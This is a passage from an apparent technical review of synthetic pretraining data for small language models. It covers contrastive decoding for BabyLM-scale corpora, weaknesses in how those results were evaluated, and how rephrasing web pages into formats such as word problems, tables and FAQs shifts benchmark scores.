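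Human judges preferred the coherence of the contrastive text 2.6 times as often as that of top-p text, but the contrastive text was less varied. Its stories from a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.83 on a measure of how rarely a text repeats its own phrases, compared with 0.94 for top-p sampling. This hardly matters to someone who wants one good answer, but a training corpus needs variety, which may be one reason Ulm and colleagues sample from the contrastive scores instead of searching for the highest-scoring text.

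A year later, O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the method to problems that a model solves by writing out its steps. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, it raised the accuracy of LLaMA-65B, a Meta model with 65 billion parameters, from 51.0 to 56.8 percent. The solutions also copied less from the question. Factual recall fell slightly, from 72.2 to 69.9 percent on a trivia test. These results gave Ulm and colleagues a reason to try the method for generating training text. But O'Brien and Lewis measured the gains while a large model was answering questions, which doesn't show that a new model can gain the same advantage by training on the output.

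### When the two models agree

When contrastive decoding is used for sampling instead of searching, it can discard preferences that both models share. Suppose both models give "door" a probability of 78 percent, "drawer" 13 percent and "window" 9 percent. All three words pass the mask and have a ratio of exactly 1. With λ at 1, contrastive decoding then picks each of them a third of the time, even though both models give "door" six times the probability of "drawer".

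O'Brien and Lewis use a formula that avoids this. It keeps the good model's probability as a starting point and multiplies it by a power of the ratio:

$$q(x) \propto p_{\text{good}}(x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{bad}}(x)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

When the models agree, the ratio is 1 and the good model's relative probabilities for the plausible tokens don't change. For the scarf sentence, setting β to 0.5 gives 44 percent for "door", 41 for "drawer" and 15 for "window", a much smaller correction than the one that gives 22, 52 and 26.

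As β grows, the ranking of tokens approaches a ranking by the ratio alone, which is what λ = 1 gives. O'Brien and Lewis found that too strong a contrast hurts performance. With β at 1, LLaMA-65B fell to 44.6 percent on GSM8K, below its score with no contrast. The smaller LLaMA models did best with β at 0.5. Ulm and colleagues kept λ at 1 throughout, so they tested contrastive sampling at only one, rather extreme setting, and a milder one could do better or worse.

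### Three ways to get a bad model

The bad model should make the same kinds of mistakes as the good model, but more often. It must also use the same tokenizer, since the score compares the two models token by token. Li and colleagues had gotten better results when the two models differed more in size, so Ulm and colleagues expected a useful contrast to be harder to get with a good model of only 100 million parameters. They therefore tried three kinds of bad model.

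An earlier checkpoint needs no extra training, because the run that produced the good model also produced it. But it is as large as the good model, so each new token takes about twice the computation, and both models have to be in memory. The experiment uses checkpoints from steps 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000.

A smaller model takes less computation to run but has to be trained first. O'Brien and Lewis estimate that a 1.5-billion-parameter amateur adds 3.25 percent to the computation of a 65-billion-parameter expert. At the scale of Ulm and colleagues, a smaller model saves less computation than their labels imply. The model they call 100 times smaller has four layers, but it still needs 192 numbers for each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Those numbers alone come to about 6 million parameters, whereas a model 100 times smaller than one with 100 million would have only 1 million in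 total.

The third option is to run the good model itself with attention dropout, which Phuc Phan and colleagues proposed in 2024. Attention is the part of the model that draws on earlier tokens to predict the next one, and dropout switches off a random share of those connections. Dropout rates in the experiment range from 10 to 70 percent. This method saves memory because it needs no second set of parameters, but the full model still has to run twice per token.

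The quality of the bad model also determines what kind of text is generated. A checkpoint close to the good model, or the good model with 10 percent dropout, usually gives tokens similar probabilities to the good model, so the sampling moves towards an even choice among the plausible tokens. At the other extreme, a model that gave every token the same probability would have no effect, leaving plain sampling within the mask. The useful contrast should lie between these extremes. In the experiment, the checkpoint from step 500 gave the best average test score. It was the earliest of the four, so an even earlier one might have done better.

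Earlier results are consistent with this. An amateur with 1.5 billion parameters raised LLaMA-65B's GSM8K score, while one with 7 billion lowered it. O'Brien and Lewis found a partly trained amateur more useful than a fully trained one.

None of these choices changes the total computation much. Predicting a token takes about a third of the computation of training on it, so generating 97 million tokens takes around 1.5 percent of the computation of one student's training run. Using a second model of the same size adds another 1.5 percent. Generation may take a larger share of the time, because a generator produces its tokens one after another. Training the good model takes more computation than generating the text, and in this case the model came from ten baseline runs.

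### How many passes the budget allows

The earlier figures of about 21 passes over the original text for the baseline and 15 for the student trained on the mixture assume a budget of 2.1 billion tokens and a corpus of 100 million tokens.

But 100 million is a count of words. The paper uses the same round figure for words and tokens, though it notes that the two differ, and it gives no exact token count. Other work on similar text allows an estimate. In *Looped GPT-BERT*, Fan, Mu and colleagues (2026) measured 1.48 tokens per word with a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens and 1.44 with 16,000, using a cleaned BabyLM corpus, two thirds of which came from the same three human sources. The BabyLM corpus in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) comes to 150 million tokens with a vocabulary of about 8,000, which gives a similar ratio if that corpus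 has the usual 100 million words.

*Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (Vaira, Chavales and Nugues, 2026) reports a higher figure of 1.95 tokens per word for BabyLM text, compared with 1.42 for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* of 1911. The higher figure is a poor guide to Ulm and colleagues' corpus. The BabyLM documents in the 2026 paper average only 8.6 words, so the two boundary markers around each one add about 0.23 tokens per word. Much of the remaining difference is probably due to transcribed speech with its speaker labels, and Ulm and colleagues had removed the speech transcripts from their corpus.

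With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a ratio of about 1.4 tokens per word seems reasonable. The 90.5 million training words then make about 127 million tokens, so the baseline makes about 17 passes over them and the mixture student about 12. The plain vocabulary of TinyStories may lower the ratio. At 1.2 tokens per word, the baseline would make 19 passes and the student 14. The mixture student gets 30 percent fewer passes over the original text than the baseline, whatever the true token count.

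### What could cause a gain

Both plain and contrastive text lowered perplexity in this experiment, plain text slightly more. There are at least four possible explanations, and the most obvious is that the synthetic text taught the students something useful.

One possibility is that the synthetic text only reduced how often the students were trained on the same text. The good model reached its lowest held-out perplexity at step 2,500, after about five passes over the corpus, and didn't improve on it in the remaining 5,500 steps, as one would expect from a model that has begun to memorise. At step 2,500, the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, was still at about 80 percent of its peak. Models usually improve as the learning rate falls towards zero, but this one had started to overfit before it could benefit. A baseline with a shorter schedule, ending at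 around 2,500 or 3,000 steps, might well have reached a lower perplexity without synthetic text. The reported perplexities come from each run's best checkpoint, so they exclude the baseline's later deterioration but still reflect its unsuitable schedule.

The balance between sources may also have shifted. TinyStories makes up 40 percent of the original corpus and Simple English Wikipedia 15 percent. According to the paper, both the openings and the held-out text are spread evenly over the four sources. If that means a quarter from each, the mixture matches the held-out text more closely than the baseline corpus does, and that alone would lower the perplexity of a model trained on it. Training a baseline on the original corpus, sampled in the same proportions, would show whether this is the case.

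The third possibility is that contrastive text does better than plain text on some of the tests only because contrastive decoding evens out token probabilities. To test whether the mask explained the gains, Ulm and colleagues generated another corpus with the mask but no bad model. It did not reproduce the gains, so they concluded that the gains come from the subtraction. But the subtraction both favours tokens to which the good model gives a higher probability than the bad one does and evens out the probabilities where the two models agree. A corpus generated by picking uniformly at random among the plausible tokens would have only the second effect. If students trained on it did as well as those trained on contrastive text, the bad model's particular mistakes would have nothing to do with the gain.

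The comparison between plain and contrastive text is otherwise the best-controlled part of the experiment. Both use the same good model, the same openings and the same number of passes, so reduced repetition or the balance of sources can't easily explain a difference between them. However, there is only one corpus for each sampling rule. The ten students in a condition have different seeds but train on the same synthetic text, so a corpus that happened to be unusually good or bad would affect all ten.

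One variant in the experiment is nearly an accidental repeat of another. It adds top-k sampling with k at 200 after the mask and the contrastive score. This extra cut removes tokens only when more than 200 pass the mask, which requires the good model's top token to have a probability below 4.8 percent and a great many others to be nearly as likely. At most positions the cut therefore removes nothing, and the corpora generated with and without it come from almost the same distribution. Yet the average improvement over the baseline was 5.7 percent with the cut and 4.9 percent without it. This gap is a rough indication of how much chance can contribute to the results.

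## What each kind of sampling did to grammar and reasoning tests

Ulm and colleagues got their lowest perplexity from plain samples and their highest average test score from contrastive text. In the table below, 30 percent of each student's training sequences are synthetic. The contrastive text was generated using the bad model that worked best, the checkpoint from step 500. "Mask only" is the control corpus, generated with the plausibility mask but no bad model.

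| Measure | Baseline | Plain sampling | Mask only | Contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 24.46 | 23.56 | 24.33 | 23.73 |
| BLiMP | 71.03 | 72.09 | 71.67 | 71.72 |
| BLiMP Supplement | 64.10 | 64.83 | 64.86 | 65.10 |
| Entity Tracking | 27.82 | 28.14 | 25.47 | 30.38 |
| EWoK | 53.18 | 53.17 | 53.03 | 53.80 |
| WUG | 66.90 | 64.67 | 66.67 | 70.55 |
| Reading times | 1.76 | 1.91 | 1.76 | 1.79 |
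| Eye movements | 3.85 | 4.31 | 4.32 | 4.42 |

Averaged over the seven tests, the relative gain over the baseline is 2.96 percent for plain sampling and 4.90 percent for contrastive decoding. Almost all of the gain from plain sampling comes from the two tests that measure how closely the model resembles human readers. On the five tests with right answers, the average gain is 0.1 percent for plain sampling and 3.7 percent for contrastive decoding.

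### The gain in perplexity

The drop in perplexity from 24.46 to 23.56 corresponds to a reduction of 0.037 in natural-log loss per token. Contrastive text lowered the loss by 0.030, so the two sampling rules differ by only 0.007.

Plain sampling's small advantage may come from keeping the rare words that people do write. A student model that seldom sees these words in 30 percent of its training text will tend to give them too little probability. Every rule that cut off the good model's unlikely words gave a higher perplexity than plain sampling, and stricter cuts raised it further. Top-p at 0.97, 0.95 and 0.90 gave 23.61, 23.74 and 23.88, and top-k at 200, 100 and 50 gave 23.65, 23.81 and 23.88. The mask alone removed most of the gain.

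Contrastive sampling applies the same mask and still reached 23.73. Subtracting the bad model probably helps by evening out the probabilities of the remaining words, so the less likely ones appear more often than with the mask alone.

### How Ulm and colleagues explain the pattern

Ulm and colleagues recommend contrastive text for models that will need multi-step inference, world knowledge or state tracking, and plain samples where the aim is low perplexity or good grammar. In their direct comparison, models trained with contrastive text did significantly better on Entity Tracking, EWoK and WUG, while those trained with plain samples did significantly better on perplexity and BLiMP.

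Their explanation is that an early checkpoint relies on shallow patterns and tends to drift off topic. Subtracting its predictions should produce text in which the next word depends more on what came before, and a student trained on that text should learn to use context. The mask-only control fits this explanation, since its students scored 2.4 points below the baseline on Entity Tracking. However, the explanation remains an intuition, because the paper does not measure how well either corpus stays on topic. It also lists the lack of a direct measure of stylistic diversity as a limitation.

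### Do the tests divide into grammar and reasoning?

The largest advantage of contrastive text over plain text, 5.9 points, is on WUG, which Ulm and colleagues count as a reasoning test. But WUG tests suffixes, so it seems more natural to count it as a linguistic test. Contrastive text would then give both the largest linguistic gain and the largest gain in tracking, and the proposed division of labour would no longer fit the results.

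WUG is also a fragile measure. The BabyLM Challenge organisers score it by how closely a model's preferences correlate with those of human participants (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*), but Ulm and colleagues report accuracy. Accuracy depends only on which of two nouns is more probable, so a slight general shift towards "-ness" or "-ity" can change many answers at once. Charpentier and colleagues also found no strong relationship between scores on this test and the amount of training.

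On BLiMP Supplement, contrastive text beat the baseline by one point but beat plain text by only 0.3, a difference that was not significant in the paper's own test. On EWoK, the advantage of contrastive text was significant but tiny, at about six more right answers per thousand questions. All four EWoK scores were between 53.0 and 53.8 percent, and guessing would give 50. The claim about reasoning therefore rests mainly on Entity Tracking.

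### Entity Tracking with different bad models

The full results for the 13 bad models, again at a 30 percent share, are less consistent than expected. If subtracting a weaker model's tendencies improves tracking, most weaker models should help at least a little.

| Bad model | Entity Tracking score |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint from step 500; 1,000; 1,500; 2,000 | 30.4; 26.2; 27.8; 27.6 |
| Attention dropout of 10; 30; 50; 70 percent | 22.6; 24.2; 28.7; 28.9 |
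| Model 5; 10; 20; 50; 100 times smaller | 28.4; 27.7; 29.3; 29.3; 29.6 |

(The paper labels the second checkpoint "100", but it saved checkpoints only every 500 steps and elsewhere lists 1,000.)

Seven of the 13 beat the baseline's 27.8, and all 13 average 27.7. With 10 percent dropout, the score fell by a relative 18.8 percent, almost to the chance level of 20 percent.

With so little dropout, the sampling is close to an even choice among the plausible words, which is the control that the experiment lacks. Since these students did badly, evening out the probabilities can't by itself explain the gain on Entity Tracking. The bad model has to differ from the good one in some useful way, as Ulm and colleagues suppose. But the checkpoint results don't neatly fit this idea, because the checkpoint from step 1,000 did worse than the two later ones, which should resemble the good model more.

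### Picking checkpoints by test score

Ulm and colleagues report each test at its own best checkpoint, so the scores in a row do not describe a single student model. The best grammar score may come from late in training and the best WUG score from early on.

Choosing the best of 16 checkpoints is especially risky on Entity Tracking. Charpentier and colleagues found that scores on this test in the 100-million-word track tend to start high, fall and then rise again during training, so the highest-scoring checkpoint could be an early one that has barely learned English. Reporting the final checkpoint, or the one with the lowest perplexity, would have avoided this.

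### Picking the best setting on the same tests

The main comparison uses the step-500 checkpoint as the bad model for contrastive decoding because, of the 13 bad models, it had the highest average on the same tests that the comparison reports. Plain sampling had no such pool of candidates to choose from. The average gain over the baseline is 2.55 percent across all 13 bad models, and also 2.55 percent across plain sampling, its six truncated versions and the mask-only corpus.

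This comparison is somewhat unfair to contrastive decoding, since nobody would choose 10 percent dropout after seeing its results. Without the two weakest dropout settings, the average for the other 11 is 3.1 percent. Still, most of the reported advantage depends on choosing the right bad model, and the experiment provides no way to choose it except by the test scores.

The truncated versions of contrastive decoding partly test whether the original gains were luck, in which case they should shrink on new corpora. Ulm and colleagues used the bad model that had given the best results to generate six more corpora with different top-k or top-p cuts, and trained ten students on each. The WUG gain over the baseline fell from 3.7 points with the first corpus to between 0.5 and 1.0 with the three top-k cuts. The Entity Tracking gain persisted. All seven corpora from this bad model scored between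 30.2 and 33.1, while plain sampling, with or without top-k or top-p, scored between 26.1 and 28.1.

The Entity Tracking score was highest with top-k at 100 (33.11), although top-k at 200 gave the best overall average. Truncation did not consistently lower grammar scores. Contrastive text with top-p at 0.90 scored 72.16 on BLiMP, slightly above the 72.09 for plain sampling.

### Resampling questions but not students

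The paper's significance test resamples questions but not student models, and with thousands of questions almost any gap can count as significant. For example, plain sampling with top-p at 0.97 scored 0.5 points below the baseline on Entity Tracking. The paper marks this gap as significant, although it reports a standard error of 1.5 points for that condition.

Vaira and colleagues show that changing the seed can reverse a result. They compared the same models trained on the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and on BabyLM text, under two seeds. With a 705-million-parameter model and 37 million words of text, the *Britannica* version led by 13.7 points on Entity Tracking under the first seed, but the BabyLM version led by 7.4 points under the second. They caution that their bootstrap intervals, which also resample questions, don't cover variation between seeds.

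The next table applies both corrections to the contrastive-decoding experiment. Its standard errors combine the errors of the two conditions. Ulm and colleagues describe those errors, at least for the baseline, as errors over ten runs. The last column compares the average for all 13 bad models with the average for all eight corpora that used no bad model.

| Measure | Contrastive minus plain, as reported | Standard error of the gap | Gap averaged over all settings |
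|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | +0.17 | 0.15 | +0.1 |
| BLiMP | −0.37 | 0.25 | −0.1 |
| BLiMP Supplement | +0.27 | 0.94 | 0.0 |
| Entity Tracking | +2.24 | 1.87 | +0.8 |
| EWoK | +0.63 | 0.42 | +0.1 |
| WUG | +5.88 | 2.85 | +1.2 |

Only the WUG gain reaches two standard errors, and it shrank on the new corpora. By the same measure, both kinds of synthetic text lowered perplexity by more than five standard errors, and plain samples raised BLiMP by about three. The evidence that mixing helped in this setup is therefore much stronger than the evidence that one kind of sampling helps reasoning and the other helps grammar. The exception is Entity Tracking with the step-500 checkpoint, where the results agree across seven corpora.

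### What a higher Entity Tracking score means

Even if that gain is real, it is unclear what these students do better. Human-written corpora can produce the same trade-off on a far larger scale. Vaira and colleagues trained small students on 10 million words, with help from larger models' predictions. Students trained on the *Britannica* scored 37.1 on Entity Tracking and 64.7 on BLiMP, while those trained on BabyLM text scored 14.8 and 71.8. They suggest the most likely reason is that an encyclopedia has long descriptive passages, frequent third-person reference and a stable topic. If so, contrastive text might raise the Entity Tracking score by changing the style of the training text, without teaching the student any reasoning.

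Models with very poor grammar can also score well on Entity Tracking. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) describes models trained on conversation that scored at most 56.4 on BLiMP, against 72.2 for a standard baseline. One of them still scored 36.0 on Entity Tracking, against the baseline's 28.1. A model so weak at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones is probably not better than the baseline at following objects between boxes.

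A student might also score higher because it copies less from the prompt. According to Charpentier and colleagues, the organisers made some of the wrong answers by copying what a box held earlier, what a neighbouring box holds or the result of the latest action, so a model's tendency to repeat text could determine its answers to many questions. The 14.8 percent in the *Britannica* comparison is below chance, so that student must have systematically preferred certain wrong answers. A student that lost such a preference would gain several points without tracking anything. Contrastive decoding is known to reduce copying from the prompt in large models, so a student might learn to copy less from contrastive text, though nobody has tested this.

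Ulm and colleagues report only one overall score. Separate scores for changed and untouched boxes would help show whether a new copying habit explains the result, since such a habit could shift both. There is some reason to doubt that the score reflects entity tracking, because earlier work on this task found robust tracking only in large models trained on a great deal of code, according to *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*.

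### Synthetic stories and grammar in other small models

Several other studies have tested how TinyStories, which made up about 40 percent of Ulm and colleagues' original corpus, affects grammar scores. Models trained on TinyStories alone do badly. In *What Should Baby Models Read?*, Yam and Paek (2024) trained models on 10 million words of TinyStories, old books, speech to children or the standard BabyLM mixture. Their 97-million-parameter models, about the size of Ulm and colleagues' students, scored 59.1 on BLiMP when trained on TinyStories, 60.5 on speech to children, 65.3 on the books and 66.0 on the mixture. TinyStories trailed the mixture by 6 to 12 points at all four model sizes where Yam and Paek tried both. EWoK scores stayed within about a point of chance throughout.

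TinyStories' weaker grammar results seem more likely to come from its lack of variety than from its simple language, because it has almost the same reading-ease score as the BabyLM mixture (105.2 and 105.9). *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation* (2025) reports that 59 percent of the stories contain "Once upon a time". *Data Efficient Pre-training for Language Models* also reports that Llama-style models learned more grammar from BabyLM text than from TinyStories. Models trained on the two corpora scored about the same on tests of using language, and results varied less between training runs with BabyLM text.

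TinyStories does little harm when it makes up half of a mixture. In *BERTtime Stories*, Theodoropoulos, Filandrianos and colleagues (2024) trained models that fill in masked words, all for the same number of steps. With 10 million words, a half-and-half mixture of BabyLM text and TinyStories scored 62.6 on BLiMP, against 62.8 for BabyLM text alone. With 100 million words, it scored 65.5 against 64.0. So the large share of stories probably did not seriously weaken Ulm and colleagues' baseline, and diluting the stories can't explain much of the gain on BLiMP. The dilution is also small. If a quarter of the openings come from each source, adding the synthetic text reduces story-like text from 40 percent of the training text to about 36 percent.

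Theodoropoulos and colleagues also ran the earlier experiment most similar to the contrastive-decoding one. They trained a small generator on the TinyStories half of the corpus, had it write new endings for those stories, and added the endings to the mixture. With 10 million words, one new ending per story lowered the average over four groups of tests from 61.5 to 60.8. With 100 million words, it raised the average from 62.3 to 62.8 or 63.1, depending on the sampling. These changes are small, and the paper doesn't report how much scores varied between runs. The generator was trained only on stories, so its text increased their share of the mixture, whereas Ulm and colleagues trained their generator on all four sources.

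Comparing the two sampling rules roughly tests the idea that models learn grammar from varied text and the rest from more predictable text. One corpus was generated with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, and the other with top-p sampling. The table shows the change from greedy to top-p. The last row, GLUE, is a collection of language-understanding tasks for which the models receive extra training.

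| Test | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | +0.4 | −1.0 |
| BLiMP Supplement | +2.1 | +1.7 |
| EWoK | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| GLUE | −1.1 | +0.9 |

In the smaller experiment, the pattern resembles the one Ulm and colleagues report. Theodoropoulos and colleagues explained it similarly, saying that more variety exposes a model to more sentence structures, while less coherent stories hurt its performance on tests of meaning and knowledge. With ten times the text, the effects on BLiMP and GLUE reversed, so this explanation is convincing only for the smaller experiment.

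Rewriting real text also had mixed effects. Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, had Llama 3.1 8B simplify 2 billion tokens of educational web text, paragraph by paragraph. They trained models of six sizes, from 28 to 500 million parameters, on either the original or the simplified version. Average BLiMP scores were the same for both. Models trained on the simplified text scored higher on BLiMP Supplement at every size, by 1.6 points on average, and lower on Entity Tracking at four of the six sizes, by 3 to 8 points. Each combination had only one pretraining run, so the consistent result on BLiMP Supplement deserves more trust than any single Entity Tracking score. With the original text, for example, the Entity Tracking score was 29.7 at 256 million parameters but 20.8 at 500 million.

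### Replications and later BabyLM entries

No one appears to have repeated the contrastive-decoding experiment. Edman and Fraser (2026) mention it briefly in *Qwenfant* among attempts at synthetic data with "limited success". They describe the text as generated on the fly, although Ulm and colleagues generated each corpus before training the students. Edman and Fraser's own entry, which used synthetic text, ranked first in the multilingual track of the 2026 BabyLM Challenge at the time of submission. They used a model with 3 billion parameters to shorten the English BabyLM text and translate it into Dutch and Chinese, which raised the average score over the three languages from 45.8 to 48.5. But the generator was trained on far more text than the competition allows for its students, so the gain may come from distillation. It doesn't show whether a model trained on a small corpus can generate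 text that improves a later model trained on the same corpus.

The 2025 competition offers little evidence for or against synthetic text. Charpentier and colleagues report that the best entries changed the training objective or the architecture. A separate track let student models learn from a larger teacher model's feedback, but none of its entries beat those in the main 100-million-word track, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026). Ulm and colleagues' scores are not directly comparable with the scores of these entries, because their student models trained on roughly 1.5 billion words, counting repeats, and the 2025 rules allowed at most 1 billion.

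Researchers have since put less weight on the tests that favoured contrastive text. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) gives the official 2026 task list, which no longer includes WUG. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) treats BLiMP Supplement, EWoK and Entity Tracking as supplementary because they appear noisier than BLiMP and COMPS, a test of whether a model knows which properties belong to which things. COMPS would suit a rerun of the experiment because Ulm and colleagues did not use it to choose their good model, checkpoints or sampling rule. The organisers also kept it hidden until two weeks before the 2025 deadline to guard against overfitting.

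## What to have the generator write, and which generator to use

Ulm and colleagues asked their generator only to continue a short opening. Projects that train larger student models usually give the generator a whole web page and an instruction for rewriting it. Niklaus and colleagues generated more than a trillion tokens to find out which combinations of instruction, generator and source page work best.

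### One sentence in several formats

Suppose a web page contains the sentence "The Alder Bridge, finished in 1931 after four years of work, carries 12,000 vehicles a day, three times as many as planned." The table shows what a generator could write from it.

| Format | Possible output |
|---|---|
| Plain prose | Completed in 1931 after four years of construction, the Alder Bridge carries about 12,000 vehicles daily, triple the intended number. |
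| Question and answer | How long did it take to build the Alder Bridge? Four years. |
| Table with a question | Planned traffic: 4,000 vehicles a day. Actual traffic: 12,000. By how much does traffic exceed the plan? By 8,000 vehicles a day. |
| FAQ | What is the Alder Bridge? A road bridge finished in 1931. How busy is it? It carries 12,000 vehicles a day, three times the number planned. |
| Tutorial | To check whether a bridge is overloaded: 1. Find the planned daily traffic (here 4,000). 2. Count the actual traffic (12,000). 3. Divide the second number by the first. |
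| Word problem | A bridge carries 12,000 vehicles a day, three times as many as planned. How many did the planners expect? 12,000 ÷ 3 = 4,000. |

The plain version teaches the student much the same thing as the original sentence. In the word problem, the student has to predict "4,000" just after reading the numbers that determine it, so training rewards division. But 4,000 is not in the source, so the generator has to calculate it and may get it wrong. For the tutorial, the generator has to invent a purpose, because the source sentence doesn't have one.

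Real output doesn't always fit the format the prompt asked for. Niklaus and colleagues print samples from SmolLM2, a Hugging Face model with 1.7 billion parameters. Given a page about the architect Paul Revere Williams, the model wrote a "word problem" in which the question was who Williams was and the solution was a short biography. Its response to the table prompt for a page on heart monitors mentions a table but doesn't contain one.

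### The Hugging Face comparison

Each student in the main comparison had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 21 billion tokens, half of them synthetic. The generator was Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. The source pages and the real half of the mixture came from the same set of web pages, which a classifier had scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for educational value.

The paper evaluates the student models on 12 tests, with three solved examples before each question. It multiplies the scores by 100, and as explained earlier, those on the multiple-choice tests are probably normalised probabilities of the right answer, not accuracies. The averages seem to weight six categories of test equally, because averaging that way reproduces the reported figures to within about 0.15 points. GSM8K is the only test in its category, so it counts three times as much as HellaSwag, which shares a category with two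 others.

| Text in the synthetic half | Average score |
|---|---|
| Word problems ("math") | 15.31 |
| Tables with a question | 14.83 |
| Varied questions and answers | 14.58 |
| FAQs | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 14.30 |
| Continuations in the same style | 13.73 |
| Guided rewrites | 13.72 |
| Condensed versions | 13.17 |
| Wikipedia-style prose | 13.14 |
| Lists of facts | 13.11 |
| Summaries | 13.01 |
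| Textbook-like passages of extracted facts | 11.81 |
| *None: DCLM web corpus alone* | 13.77 |
| *None: educational pages alone* | 11.82 |

The study introduced four formats (word problems, tables, FAQs and tutorials) and took the other eight from earlier projects. Seven of those eight beat the educational pages they were generated from, but only the varied questions and answers clearly beat DCLM. Even a bland paraphrase was therefore worth adding to this corpus, although switching to DCLM would have helped more.

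Hugging Face reports that the four new formats were the best of nine the team designed, and that the other five (articles, commentaries, discussions, explanations and narratives) did no better than DCLM. Choosing the best formats by the same tests used to report their scores exaggerates their lead, and the tutorials' lead of 0.53 is close to the variation between training runs. However, the team repeated the comparison with five other families of small generators. Every family's average over the four formats was above DCLM's score, ranging from 14.49 for Qwen 3 to 16.55 for SmolLM2, so the four formats' lead as a group is unlikely to be due to chance.

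The team also trained students on synthetic text alone.

| Format | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half real |
|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| FAQs | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

For tutorials, the mixture was about two points better than either half alone. For word problems, the difference was 0.11, which is too small to be meaningful, so real text added little to the average.

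### Which abilities rise and which fall

The results differ greatly between tests, which the averages don't show. This table gives the results for nine of the twelve tests, again with Gemma 3 1B as the generator. WikiTableQuestions consists of questions about tables from Wikipedia.

| Test | DCLM alone | Educational pages alone | With word problems | With tables | With FAQs | With tutorials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
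| SQuAD | 42.56 | 34.54 | 53.81 | 47.37 | 50.20 | 45.49 |
| DROP | 16.55 | 12.33 | 16.04 | 14.64 | 16.50 | 17.98 |
| ARC | 15.26 | 17.31 | 20.73 | 22.76 | 21.57 | 21.34 |
| MMLU | 12.78 | 12.15 | 14.37 | 14.66 | 14.22 | 14.11 |
| GSM8K | 10.87 | 10.85 | 12.36 | 11.24 | 10.85 | 10.54 |
| WikiTableQuestions | 19.31 | 15.01 | 20.30 | 21.61 | 16.80 | 17.29 |
| HellaSwag | 9.25 | 7.51 | 7.68 | 7.38 | 7.70 | 7.71 |
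| PIQA | 7.42 | 5.73 | 6.11 | 5.94 | 6.09 | 6.07 |
| WinoGrande | 3.90 | 2.63 | 3.12 | 2.88 | 2.74 | 3.71 |

Compared with DCLM, all four formats raised scores on SQuAD (reading comprehension) and on ARC and MMLU (factual knowledge), but lowered them on HellaSwag and PIQA (everyday knowledge). Tables written by SmolLM2 produced the largest gain in the paper, 18.72 points on SQuAD, while tables written by Gemma gained only 4.81. Niklaus and colleagues interpret the mix of gains and losses as a trade-off between specialised knowledge and common sense. They think rephrasing removes some of the variety of natural text, and mixing in real text restores it.

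The column for educational pages suggests that the students did worse than DCLM on everyday knowledge mainly because their real text consisted of educational pages, which seldom describe everyday actions such as pouring batter into a pan. Students trained on those pages alone scored only 7.51 on HellaSwag and 5.73 on PIQA. Adding generated word problems, FAQs or tutorials raised both scores slightly, and the word-problem mixture beat the educational pages alone on all twelve tests.

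HellaSwag scores fell when rephrased text replaced real text entirely. Students trained only on synthetic text scored between 6.05 and 6.99, below the 7.51 of students trained on the educational pages. Restoring half of the real text raised scores to between 7.38 and 7.71. The choice of real text had a larger effect. When DCLM replaced the educational pages in the tutorial mixture, HellaSwag rose to 8.87 and PIQA to 7.28, close to the scores of students trained on DCLM alone.

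*BeyondWeb* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues at DatologyAI, 2025) also points to a small loss in accuracy on HellaSwag. It trained students on RedPajama, a lightly filtered web corpus, either alone or with 40 percent of the tokens replaced by questions and answers made from its pages. The replacement changed HellaSwag accuracy by −0.7, 0 and −1.4 points for students with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and raised accuracy on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage, by 4.4 to 5.7 points. Translation can involve a similar trade-off. *How Can Synthetic Data Improve Multilingual Language Model Pretraining?* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that translated English text adds world knowledge but somewhat reduces fluency.

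### Learning the subject or the format of the test

Several of the synthetic formats look much like SQuAD, which pairs questions about a paragraph with short answers. Niklaus and colleagues' own results show that their warning about matching the benchmark's format applies here.

Four of the twelve formats (varied questions, FAQs, word problems and tables) have prompts that ask for questions with answers. Students trained on these formats scored between 47.4 and 53.8 on SQuAD, while students trained on the other eight scored between 34.5 and 45.5. Including questions matters less on ARC, where the two groups' scores overlap (20.7 to 22.8 with questions, 17.5 to 21.3 without).

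SQuAD also accounts for much of the lead over DCLM. In a plain average of the other eleven tests, the lead is 0.62 points for tables, 0.45 for word problems and 0.26 for tutorials, while FAQs fall 0.02 behind. The result is weak evidence that FAQs make a better general-purpose corpus than DCLM, though a developer who wants a model that answers questions about documents may still value the SQuAD gain, whatever its cause.

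*Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, Seto and colleagues, 2024), an early paper on rephrasing web pages for pretraining, attributed part of its gain to styles that resemble those of the tests. To test how much style alone helps, *BeyondWeb* increased the share of real conversational text, such as forum answers and customer support, while keeping the training budget at 20 billion tokens. Increasing the share from 3.7 to 20 percent raised average accuracy from 43.2 to 44.0, and increasing it to 50 percent raised accuracy only to 44.1.

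In other experiments in the same study, adding rephrased text raised scores by 3.4 to 4.4 points, so a conversational style explains at most part of the benefit. But all 14 tests were multiple-choice or yes-or-no, so the experiment doesn't rule out a large format effect on a test like SQuAD, where the student has to write the answer.

A format that resembles a test can also teach a real skill. Word problems gave the only clear gain on GSM8K, and tables gave the largest gain on WikiTableQuestions. A student model trained on billions of tokens of tables may well have become better at reading them. Testing it with new questions about the same tables in an unfamiliar layout would help to distinguish better table reading from familiarity with the format.

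### Which pages to rephrase, and what to mix with them

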